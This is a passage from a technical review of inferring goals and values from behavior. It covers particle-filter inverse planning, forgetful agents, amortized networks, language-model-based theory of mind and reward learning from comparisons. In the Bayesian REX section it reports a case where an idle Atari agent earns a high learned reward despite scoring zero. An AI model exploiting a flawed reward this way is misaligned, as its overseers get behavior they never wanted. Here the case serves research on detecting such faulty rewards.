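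Their solution is to consider goals only when the agent's actions suggest them. After each move, a simple statistical model of English spelling completes the partial words on the table. If the agent has put *i* on top of *n* and *k*, the model might propose *pink*. The program then simulates how an agent trying to spell *pink* would have acted from the beginning, and weights the guess by how well the simulation explains the observed moves. It divides this weight by the probability that the spelling model would propose the word, since otherwise words the model proposes often would get too much weight. If the agent next puts a *t* on top of the *p* block, *pink* is no longer a plausible goal, and the program drops it.

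In an experiment, 100 people watched videos of such towers and typed their guesses as the tower grew. The researchers measured how much the models' guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The combined method scored 0.33 to 0.36, and did best with only two particles.
- Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31.
- The spelling model alone scored 0.30 to 0.32.
- Two randomly chosen halves of the participants scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

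The differences between the models are small. The clearest evidence that people think about plans comes from scenes where some obvious completions made no sense as goals. In those scenes, both people and the combined method were considerably more accurate than the spelling model alone.

The agent in this version is simpler than the one in the maze. It searches within a fixed budget and then chooses its actions by the Boltzmann rule, so the randomness is in its actions again. A plain search that spreads out evenly from the current state matched people's guesses slightly better than A* did. The researchers suggest that people may not imagine others' searches in detail when there are many possible goals. A rough model of limited planning may therefore be enough to explain human judgments, though this doesn't show that it can recover someone's real goal.

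Zhi-Xuan reports that this algorithm takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action and is as accurate as exact inference over as many as 800 goals. Zhi-Xuan also reports that SIPS can process 10 to 75 actions a second on one processor and is 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning. The 2020 figures support a speedup in that range only for the maze. By average time per step, SIPS was about 180 times faster there, 38 times faster on intrusion detection and 15 times faster on block words. The code is now much faster and takes 0.013 seconds per step on one maze.

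### What the agent believes

In the tasks so far, the agent knows the layout of the world. Of the additions to the neighborhood model, false beliefs required the most computation. Zhi-Xuan and others have extended SIPS to handle beliefs in two stages.

In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the agent has perfect knowledge but the observer doesn't. The program creates one particle for each combination of goal and possible starting state, and multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of each action. Because nothing in this world happens at random, the particles cover every possibility and the result is exact.

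*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) describes an agent who may also be uncertain or wrong. To keep the number of beliefs finite, the researchers divide the agent's confidence into k equal parts and consider every way of distributing them over n possible states. The number of beliefs is the binomial coefficient

C(n + k − 1, k)

If a key is in one of three boxes and k is 3, there are 10 possible beliefs, such as "two thirds in box 1, one third in box 2". The program scores each belief with every goal and every starting state. According to Zhi-Xuan, it does this without solving a POMDP exhaustively. The number of beliefs still rises quickly, and for the neighborhood's ten shops, k = 3 gives about 179 million. The researchers keep the number of states, n, small by considering only those that fit the observer's first view of the scene.

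### An agent who forgets

A person can also have false beliefs because they have forgotten something. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) gives the example of someone who looks for a phone in several unlikely places because they don't remember where they left it. The paper's simulated agent plans as well as possible, but from a faulty memory.

The agent starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom and two exits at the top. An object in the room, such as a ball, shows which exit is correct. The agent sees only a small grid around itself, so it must look into the room, remember the object and walk to the matching exit. A faster trip earns a larger reward. At every step, each of the agent's memories of the object vanishes with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, the memory from a single look has about an 8 percent chance of lasting five steps.

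The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each of a range of values of θ, and the agents developed different habits:

- With a perfect memory, the agent takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right exit.
- At θ = 0.4, it looks several times before it leaves.
- At θ = 0.7, it sometimes sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- At θ = 1, it doesn't look at all and guesses.

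An observer who assumed a good memory would find the repeated looks puzzling, and might conclude that the agent enjoys being in the room.

To infer θ, Zhu and colleagues use *nested particle filtering*. Each outer particle is a value of θ with its own set of inner particles, which are possible memories. When the observer sees a new action, the program updates every inner memory by letting parts of it decay at the rate θ. It then computes what an agent with that memory would believe, and looks up how probable the action is under the policy trained for that θ. Values of θ gain weight if their memories make the action likely.

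Forgetting makes each belief update take more computation. An ordinary Bayesian agent can revise its last belief with each new observation. But when an agent forgets something, everything it concluded from that memory changes, so the program has to recompute the agent's beliefs from the entire remembered history. The time per update grows in proportion to the number of steps so far. The time for exact inference over every possible corrupted history would grow faster than exponentially.

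In the tests, the observer started with equal probabilities for eleven values of θ from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, its average estimate was off by 0.0087. The error had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps, or four or five trips through the maze. Some values were hard to tell apart at first because similar memories often lead to the same actions. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the observer took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6.

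The researchers also trained an assistant that used these estimates to help simulated users. It could remind the user of what they had seen, for a small penalty, or tell them what to do, for a larger one. It mostly left users with good memories alone and gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It gave direct instructions to users who forgot almost immediately, since reminders would not have helped them.

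All the users in these experiments were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the observer assumed. The true value of θ was always one of the observer's eleven candidate values. The observer also knew the user's goal and had to infer only the bias, while a value-learning system would have to infer both. If the goal were unknown, the researchers would need a trained policy for every combination of goal and memory. They accept that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

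### What a goal leaves out

These methods need someone to describe the world in a form that a planner can search. SIPS uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a programmer lists the facts that can be true and the conditions and effects of every action. It is hard to describe a career or a friendship in this format, unlike a maze or a tower of blocks. Zhu and colleagues likewise give their observer the rules of the maze.

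SIPS can in principle work with numerical rewards, but in the experiments the agent always had one goal from a finite set. Knowing someone's goal explains where they are heading, but not how much they care about it or what they would choose if it became unavailable. With ten particles per hypothesis, SIPS would need 10,000 particles to cover the 1,000 reward functions of the neighborhood with three kinds of shop.

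SIPS also models only a narrow range of biases. An agent with a small search budget can overlook a key, and one with a poor memory can go back to check something twice, but neither can be tempted. Suppose SIPS observed the Naive person who sets out for the café and gives in at the donut shop. If its list of goals included both meals, wanting a donut would fully explain the walk, and SIPS would probably infer that the person had wanted one all along. SIPS accepts any planner that can return a partial plan, so someone could replace A* with a planner that discounts hyperbolically, but nobody working on SIPS appears to have done so.

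Even limited search hasn't become standard in this line of work. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote, infers goals from verbal descriptions with an optimal A* planner and the Boltzmann rule. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out the kinds of approximate rationality that Evans, Shah, Alanqary and their colleagues had modeled, but defends the choice as widely used and able to account for unsystematic errors.

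## Training a network in advance so that inference is cheap

Because Zhu and colleagues trained their policies before they observed anyone, inferring how forgetful a user was took no new planning. Researchers call this approach *amortized inference*, after the way a business spreads the price of a machine over everything the machine produces. Training the neural network on simulated people takes a lot of computing, but it happens only once, and inference for each real person then takes little.

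### What the network learns

A researcher can amortize the planner, so that trying out a hypothesis no longer requires a new plan. An ordinary policy covers one agent. An amortized policy takes the agent's parameters, θ, as an extra input, and θ may include utilities, beliefs about the world or a discount strength. The network, with weights w, gives the probability π_w(a | s, θ) of action a in state s for any agent in the family. For each training episode, the program draws a new θ from the prior and lets the network act as that agent. It adjusts the weights to make this average as large as possible:

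E_θ E[Σ γᵗ R_θ(s_t, a_t)]

R_θ is the reward function for θ. The inner average is over one agent's episodes, and the outer average is over all the agents. After training, the likelihood of a walk is the product of π_w(a_t | s_t, θ) over its steps.

This objective produces agents who do what is best by their own standards, which leaves out the Naive person. To amortize a Naive planner, a researcher could run the slow version written by Evans and colleagues for many values of θ, then train the network to copy its choices by maximizing the average of log π_w(a | s, θ).

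A researcher can also amortize the posterior, which removes the search over θ as well. A second kind of network, q_φ(θ | x), takes the observed behavior x and returns a probability distribution over θ. The program trains it in three steps:

1. It draws θ from the prior.
2. It simulates the behavior x of an agent with those parameters.
3. It adjusts the weights φ to raise log q_φ(θ | x).

Over many simulated agents, this minimizes

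L(φ) = −E[log q_φ(θ | x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far the network's answer is from the exact posterior. Its average equals L(φ) plus a term that doesn't depend on φ, so minimizing L(φ) brings the network as close as it can get to the exact posterior, without the program having to compute that posterior.

In the corridor, for example, suppose the program simulates 500 people who prefer donuts and 500 who prefer the café, for three days each. About 72 of the donut-lovers and 26 of the café-lovers will choose donuts on the first two days and the café on the third. A network that minimizes L(φ) will therefore give the donut hypothesis a probability of 0.73 whenever it receives that sequence, as Bayes' rule did.

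### When the training pays for itself

Amortization saves computing only if the observer uses the network often enough:

break-even count = cost of training ÷ (cost of one inference by planning − cost of one inference with the network)

Suppose a researcher trains a posterior network on a million simulated walks through random neighborhoods. Simulating each walk requires computing one plan, and updating the network takes about as much computing again, so training takes as much computing as two million plans. Running the trained network takes almost none. The table shows how many people the observer has to study before training saves computing overall, if each person lives in a different neighborhood.

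| Method that the network replaces | Plans per person | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration of the 375,000 hypotheses | 375,000 | 6 |
| MCMC with 5,000 proposals | 5,000 | 400 |
| Ramírez and Geffner's method with 20 goals | 40 | 50,000 |

If everyone lived in the same neighborhood, the observer could store the 375,000 plans and reuse them for each new person, which is already a form of amortization. A network is more useful when the map changes, or when θ varies continuously and no list of stored plans can cover every value.

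If planning requires training a network, an amortized planner can save computing time within a single inference, because MCMC would otherwise have to train a new network for every proposal. If a network for the whole family of agents took 20 times as long to train as a network for one agent, it would start saving time after 20 proposals.

### Agents with the wrong idea of the task

An animal that does badly in an experiment may be acting optimally given a mistaken belief about how the experiment works. *Inverse rational control* looks for the mistaken belief and the rewards that would make the animal's behavior optimal. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested the approach on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a colored light gives an unreliable hint about whether there is any. Each step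 the animal walks reduces its reward by 0.2, and pressing the button that opens a box reduces it by 0.3. Food adds 1, and resting between the boxes adds 0.2.

Food appeared in the first box at a rate of 0.15 per time step and disappeared at a rate of 0.05, but the simulated animal assumed 0.2 and 0.1. It made similar mistakes about the second box and the lights. Wu and colleagues divided the animal's confidence about each box into a limited number of levels, which made the problem small enough for ordinary planning without a neural network. They then alternated between estimating the animal's hidden beliefs at each moment and adjusting θ to make its actions more probable, recomputing the Q-values for each new θ.

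From 5,000 time steps of behavior, the observer recovered parameters close to the true ones, and a new agent with these parameters behaved much like the original. The observer's estimates had food appearing more often and disappearing less often than the animal assumed. These errors alone would make the animal open the boxes more often. The observer offset them by overestimating the penalty for pressing the button, and so attributed part of the animal's false belief to a dislike of pressing buttons.

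Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, amortized the planner so that they could study a richer task, one that neuroscientists already use with animals in virtual reality. A firefly blinks briefly somewhere on the ground, and the animal has to steer to that spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the animal must work out its position from how fast the ground seems to move past. Position, speed and confidence all vary continuously, so the possible beliefs cannot be listed in a table.

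Kwon and colleagues trained one policy network that received the agent's current belief and its θ, and a second network that estimated Q-values to guide the training. They drew a new θ for every episode, so the policy covered agents with different rewards and different assumptions about the task. They approximated each belief by a normal distribution, which is easy to update.

To infer the θ of an observed agent, their program had to allow for the agent's private impressions of its own movement, which nobody else can measure. It repeated two steps:

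1. It drew 50 samples of what the agent might have perceived and believed, given the current estimate of θ.
2. It adjusted θ by gradient ascent to make those perceptions and the agent's actions more probable on average.

With 500 trials of 5 to 15 time steps each, the estimates closely matched the true values. More trials made the likelihood smoother and moved its peak closer to the truth. A laboratory animal repeats the task hundreds of times, so 500 trials is a realistic amount of data. However, the test agents were simulated and behaved rationally according to a θ from the family. Kwon and colleagues had no other method to compare theirs with, because no other algorithm could solve the problem with continuous states and actions.

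The same approach can help with single choices, where the heavy computation is in modeling how people compare the options. Suppose a person is undecided between a cheap café with dull food and an expensive one with good food. Adding a third café, as expensive as the second but with worse food, can make the second more attractive. The choice rule in this reference can't reproduce this effect, because under it a new option never changes the relative odds of the other two. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues note in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* that cognitive scientists have models of such effects, but that these are intractable. Preference learning has therefore relied on simplified variants of the Bradley–Terry model, which for two options is the noisily rational rule. De Peuter and colleagues developed a tractable surrogate for one of the cognitive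 models and reported that it inferred people's utilities better than existing methods did. They tested it on large sets of human choices as well as in simulations, so their results are stronger evidence about people than the firefly results.

### Predicting agents without planning

The most complete form of amortization leaves out the planner. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict what an agent would do next, using only examples of how other agents had behaved. One part of ToMnet summarizes the agent's past episodes, another summarizes the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up with and the squares it will visit. Training maximizes the probability that ToMnet assigns to the agent's actual behavior.

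The researchers started with agents that moved at random on an 11-by-11 grid, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five possible actions. The exact answer is easy to compute for these agents, and ToMnet's predictions came close to it. The right prediction depends on the population an agent comes from. In one population, most agents nearly always repeated a single action, so an agent that had stepped left once would do so again with a probability of about 0.96. In a more varied population, the probability was 0.25. A network's predictions were worse for agents from a population it hadn't trained on, but training on a mixture of populations largely fixed this.

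The other experiments used agents with goals. In one, each agent preferred one of four objects and planned its route by value iteration. ToMnet could identify the preference from a few isolated steps. In another, the agents were neural networks of three kinds. Some were blind, some saw the nearest squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 agents, ToMnet made good predictions for 120 new ones. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed the left-hand wall and those that followed the right-hand wall. Nobody had specified this difference in advance, so such a network can find patterns that a hand-written family would miss.

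Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested whether ToMnet could predict behavior based on false beliefs. An agent saw its preferred object, walked away to a required stop, and then sometimes the objects were swapped. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent went back to where the object had been. ToMnet received the whole map, including the swap, and still predicted that the agent would return there, though it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent. The results were similar when the training examples contained no swaps.

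A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributes this success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10 percent of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. It also notes that such networks need millions of training examples, far more than young children need. The original result without any changes in training counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Either way, the evidence comes from small grids.

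For value learning, the larger problem is that ToMnet outputs predictions instead of a reward function. To make it report an agent's beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on beliefs that the simulated agents reported, and they concede that this probably won't scale. A network like this could correctly predict that Fred will smoke tomorrow without indicating whether he wants to. It is better suited to tasks that only require prediction. For example, *ToMCAT* (2025) uses ToMnet's three-part design to help agents predict their teammates.

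### Guesses that a planner checks

A network can also propose a few likely explanations for a planner to evaluate. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) applies this combination to a problem in which one agent reasons about another. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten blocks, Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, so she has 45 possible goals. Bob wants to help or hinder her, but he has to infer her goal from her movements. An observer trying to infer Bob's intention must therefore consider what Bob thinks Alice wants, and there are 90 combinations of their goals.

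Jha and colleagues trained a posterior network with the objective L(φ) above to propose goals for Alice. The program then planned for each proposed goal and gave it the weight

P(θ) × P(x | θ) ÷ q_φ(θ | x)

Dividing by q_φ makes the same correction that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made for their spelling model's proposals. With six of the 90 hypotheses, the method identified Bob's intention about as accurately as exact inference did. It was much less accurate when the researchers replaced the network with uniformly random proposals.

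The network didn't have to be very accurate to be useful. It predicted Alice's goal correctly only about 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for random guessing. If each proposal had a 17 percent chance of being right, five proposals would include the right goal 61 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random ones. The planner can then identify the right goal among them. This division of labor seems sensible, because the network's mistakes mostly waste some planning, whereas without a planner they would go straight into the answer.

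In another test, three cars met at an intersection, and the program had to predict what each driver would do. Drivers couldn't see everything, and sometimes honked if they inferred that another driver hadn't noticed a car. Nine hypotheses were enough to match the accuracy of exact inference, which needed 72. A version of ToMnet trained on the same task never correctly predicted a honk. Jha and colleagues' method still did better than ToMnet and random proposals on scenes with four cars and on scenes with one inattentive driver, neither of which had appeared in training.

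These savings are measured in hypotheses and leave out the computation used for training. With only 90 hypotheses, the network would have to replace many exact inferences to make up for its training. If each exact inference took 90 plans, a million training examples at one plan each would take as much planning as about 11,000 exact inferences. The method would save computation after far fewer inferences with a longer list of goals, or when the observed agents also reason about each other, because every level of reasoning multiplies the planning that exact inference requires.

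### More goals than anyone could list

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without knowing which house the player has in mind. They share a reward function that only the player knows, a setup called an *assistance game*. The reward is 1 for a block in the right place and −1 for a block in the wrong place.

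The assistant can act well without knowing the whole house. If placing a block has an 80 percent chance of being right and a 20 percent chance of being a mistake, its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these rewards and the player's next actions. During training, a search procedure used the predictions to compare possible futures, as the program AlphaZero does for board games.

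For comparison, they trained assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from trial and error without searching. The table shows the results with a simulated player in 1,000 houses that hadn't appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
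| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO assistants mostly learned to build nothing, because early in training most blocks they placed were wrong. AssistanceZero saved the player about a fifth of the work. Removing the search after training made no real difference, so the network had apparently learned what the search could contribute. In a study, real players also took significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

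The simulated player was a network that had learned to imitate people, so Laidlaw and colleagues didn't need to write a list of biases. The most useful simulated players combined imitation with some search. But these players receive the intended house as an input, so training them requires behavior with known goals, as Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method does. Mistakes in building are also fairly easy to interpret, since few people are tempted to build the wrong roof. The result shows that inference can be practical even with a huge number of possible goals, but it is little evidence about whether a network could distinguish someone who prefers the café but gives in to donuts from someone who prefers donuts.

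### Language models in place of the planner

Language models have already learned a great deal about human behavior from text, so a researcher can use one without training a network for each task. A model can do part or all of the inference. In NIPE, which infers goals from verbal descriptions, GPT-3.5 only translates the description into code. An ordinary planner then works out what the person would do, and the program discards any translation that doesn't run. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to infer the goals directly, its answers agreed moderately well with people's on the simpler stories, but NIPE's agreed better overall.

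*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) also used a language model in place of the planner. GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in food. At each step, it estimated the probability of each action under each hypothesis, and the estimates were combined using Bayes' rule. In the paper's main example, a person walks past a Chinese restaurant until they can see that a Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second.

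The combined method gave this explanation a probability of 48.4 percent, averaged over ten runs. Asking the same model directly gave 1.2 percent, and asking it to reason step by step gave 11.9 percent. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, as an observer who only counted meals would. When the Japanese restaurant was open, the combined method gave the same explanation 0.3 percent. The experiment covers only one path, and the researchers chose which hypotheses counted as right, but the differences are large.

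Using a language model this way replaces the computation for each plan with a query, but it does not reduce the number of hypotheses. If each hypothesis needs a separate query at each step, 20 hypotheses over a 20-step walk need 400 queries.

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used models with up to 405 billion parameters to estimate the probability of each action, given a goal and a belief. Training such a large model would take a lot of computing, so they trained a small one on 1,000 computer-generated videos labeled with the person's goals and beliefs. They then multiplied the large model's probability for each action by the ratio of the small model's probability after training to its probability before training. If training doubled the small model's probability that the person opens the fridge, the large model's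 probability also doubled, before all the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1.

They tested the method on 600 questions about 134 videos of someone looking for things in an apartment. The method answered 81.3 percent correctly, 4.6 percent better than the best earlier method. People answered 93.0 percent correctly. Without the small model's help, the largest model scored 69.4 percent and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 65.2 percent. These models are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones would probably do better.

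Accuracy on such questions doesn't show that the probabilities are good enough to infer values. Zhang and colleagues write the true probability of an action as the language model's estimate plus an error, and the errors accumulate over the steps. Suppose the model rates every action 10 percent more probable under one goal than under another, when the two probabilities should be equal. After 36 actions, the average number in the videos, the first goal would look 31 times as probable as the second.

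Leaving out the planner also removes the parameters that describe how the person plans. Evans and colleagues' model has a parameter for how steeply the person discounts the future, which a researcher can change to see what else the person would do. A language model may well predict that people who want to eat at the café sometimes end up with donuts. But there is no obvious way to tell how much temptation its predictions imply, or whether they imply the same amount at every step. Two queries about the same person might return probabilities that no single way of planning could produce.

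### People outside the training family

A posterior network returns an answer for any behavior, even behavior unlike its training data. If someone walks back and forth between the café and the donut shop and never enters either, an observer who plans for each hypothesis will find the walk improbable under all of them, a sign that the hypotheses leave something out. A posterior network outputs only the relative probabilities of the hypotheses, so it may favor one without showing that all of them fit badly. Jha and colleagues' method keeps this check because a planner scores every proposal, which may partly explain why it worked for the inattentive driver.

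The network can also be wrong about people who belong to the family. Training minimizes the average error, so rare behavior has little influence on it. In the earlier street example, the Sophisticated person takes the detour only if a meal at the café is worth between 10.7 and 12. Suppose the program draws that value evenly between 0 and 20 and makes a third of its simulated people Sophisticated. Without noise in their choices, only about one walk in 46 would be a detour, although detours reveal the most about temptation. A researcher could simulate more detours, but without a correction the network would overestimate how common detours and the people who take them are.

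The form of the network's output can also cause errors. After ten days in the corridor, the observer who allowed for temptation was left with two explanations: the person prefers donuts, or prefers the café but gives in to temptation. If the network can return only a single normal distribution over the difference between the two utilities, it has to put most of the probability near the middle, on people who hardly care which meal they get, which fits neither explanation well.

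With an amortized planner, the observer searches for the θ that makes the behavior most probable, and may settle on one for which the network plans badly because its mistakes happen to resemble the person's. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Shah and colleagues' value iteration network, where planning errors led to errors in the inferred reward. Checking the network's plans at the final θ against those of a slow, exact planner would catch some of these cases and would require computing only a few extra plans.

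Amortization doesn't help researchers choose which biases to model. Kwon and colleagues' network can find an agent's mistaken idea of the task only if they included that mistake as a parameter, and Jha and colleagues' network learned from agents that the researchers had programmed. To add a bias, researchers have to simulate people who have it and train the network again. For example, before a network could learn to recognize the physician who settles on asthma too early, someone would have to program a simulated physician who does so.

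## Learning rewards from comparisons, with no planner inside the inference

Training a network in advance moves the planning out of each inference but still requires simulating people who plan. Learning from comparisons avoids that simulation. The observer shows a person two finished walks, asks which one they prefer, and infers the reward function from many such answers. Because the person only has to judge the walks rather than find them, the observer needs no model of how the person plans.

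### Two walks instead of 95 trillion

The likelihood of an answer comes from the noisily rational rule, applied to whole walks:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(R(B) − R(A))))

R(A) is the total reward along walk A. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, usually with β set to 1. In the corridor, a café-lover's walk to the café is worth −1 − 1 + 4 = 2 and the walk to the donut shop is worth −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so the person picks the café walk with probability 0.73. These totals equal the Q-values, but computing them takes no planning, because the observer already has both walks and only needs to add up the rewards along each.

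Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe comparisons and demonstrations with one formula. They treat both as a choice from a set of options, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. In a comparison, the set contains the two walks on show. In a demonstration, it contains every walk the person could have taken, which in the 20-step lunch problem is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. The probability of a demonstrated walk is therefore

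P(walk) = exp(βR(walk)) / Z

where Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(βR) over all 95 trillion walks. On a small grid, a program can compute this sum with a table, much as value iteration does. But the table grows with the world. When people had to find out which of ten shops were open, one plan took 1.2 billion updates. Scoring a comparison between two 20-step walks takes about 40 additions and one exponential, however large the world is.

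With a comparison, the observer also knows what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer of a demonstration can only guess which options the person was choosing from. For example, a person who has never heard of the café didn't choose the donut shop over it, but the formula treats them as if they had.

But each comparison gives little information. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, while a 20-step walk could in principle carry 46 bits. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the answer can show that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal, whereas a single demonstration narrows down both the goal and the preference about the rug.

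### Estimating the sum over all walks

Before comparisons became common, several researchers kept learning from demonstrations and looked for ways to compute Z with fewer operations. The formula for demonstrated walks comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008). Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the observed routes, such as the miles driven on highways. They chose the distribution that makes no route more likely than these averages require, and proved that it has this exponential form.

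Their algorithm computes Z exactly. It works backward from the destination, as value iteration does, but adds up the exponentials of all the options at each state instead of keeping the best one. It then works forward from the start to predict how often a driver would use each road. If the predictions differ from the observed driving, the algorithm adjusts the rewards and repeats both passes.

The researchers tested it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of recorded driving and a road network of over 300,000 states. For 53 percent of the test trips, the most probable route shared at least 90 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 43 percent when they assumed that drivers take the fastest route, and about 51 percent with the action-by-action choice rule used by Ramachandran and Amir. So planning inside the inference was already possible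 in a large world with real people in 2008. But this problem was easier than the lunch problem because a turn always leads to the same road, the researchers looked for one best set of 22 weights instead of a posterior, and they considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes.

A robot arm has no such road map. Its positions vary continuously, and nobody knows exactly how objects will move when it touches them, so there is no table to fill in. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from M sampled movements:

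Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is a sampled movement and q(τⱼ) is the probability of sampling it. Dividing by q makes the same correction as for the spelling model's proposals. The quality of the estimate depends heavily on q. Random 20-step walks seldom reach the café, so an estimate based on them will usually leave out the walks that contribute most to the sum. The best samples come from an agent that already pursues the current reward function well. Finn and colleagues therefore trained a robot and its reward function together. The robot practiced with the current reward, its attempts improved the estimate of Z, and the better estimate improved the reward. This worked on two manipulation tasks with a real robot, which learned from human demonstrations.

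Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a contest between two networks. A policy network acts, and a second network learns to distinguish its actions from an expert's. That second network has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, π is the policy's own probability of taking it, and f is a learned function. The program rewards the policy for actions that look like the expert's, trains the second network on the policy's new attempts, and repeats. Once the policy's actions match the expert's, f measures how much better each action is than the average action in that state. Fu and colleagues split f into a reward for the state and a term for what the state leads to, so that the reward would still work in a changed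 environment. In their tests, the reward did work in changed environments, where earlier methods mostly failed.

These methods replace thousands of separate planning runs with one long run, in which the policy improves a little after each change to the reward. They still assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal apart from random error, so learning from a demonstrator who gives in to temptation would require building that behavior into the policy.

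### A hundred thousand reward functions in five minutes

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) measured how much computation comparisons save when the observer wants a full posterior. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses MCMC as PolicyWalk does, but with the comparison likelihood, so it never plans during the inference. For each Atari game, they used 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked from worst to best, which gave 66 pairs.

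1. The program trains a neural network to summarize each screen as 64 numbers. It learns these features by predicting things such as the next screen, or how far apart in time two screens are, and by predicting the rankings.
2. It freezes the network, adds up the 64 features over all the screens of each recording, and stores the totals.
3. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features and runs MCMC over the weights. To score a proposal, it multiplies 12 stored totals by 64 weights, which takes 768 multiplications, and compares the results with the rankings.

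Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours of training on a high-end graphics processor for a single sample. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take 114 years.

The five minutes don't include learning the features or training an agent to play the game. Brown and colleagues trained the agent with PPO after the inference, using the average of the sampled reward functions. The table compares the agent's average scores with the best of the 12 recordings and with two other methods. T-REX also learns from rankings, but it produces one reward function instead of a posterior. GAIL imitates demonstrations directly, and it was given ten that were about as good as the best recording.

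| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

The agent played better than every recording it learned from. It could do this because a ranking shows which changes in play are improvements, whereas an observer who assumes that mediocre play is nearly optimal will infer a reward function that favors mediocre play. But the rankings came from the true game scores, so they contained no human error.

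The posterior also helped detect faulty rewards. In Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing could survive until the emulator timed out. Its predicted reward averaged 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained agents, although its true score was zero. But its predicted reward varied widely across the sampled reward functions, and in the worst 5 percent of them it was below −1,557. The check worked less well in Breakout, where the idle agent looked safer than the weakest trained one until the researchers added two more ranked recordings.

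Planning inside the inference still has an advantage on small grids, where planning takes little compute. Brown and colleagues found that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX when given more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings. If the demonstrator plans well, modeling the planner makes it possible to extract information that a comparison doesn't contain.

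### Where the planning went

By then, comparisons had already proved practical with human judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at the same time:

1. A policy network plays a game or controls a simulated robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximize the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
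3. A reward network learns to predict the person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry model.

The planning is in the training of the policy, and fitting the reward network needs none of it. The total is roughly

cost of learning = cost of fitting the comparisons + cost of training one policy

Learning rewards from comparisons adds planning time to the total computing time only once, whereas Bayesian inverse planning multiplies it by the number of hypotheses. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training cost about $25 in computing and five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage cost $36, so labeling was at least as expensive as computing.

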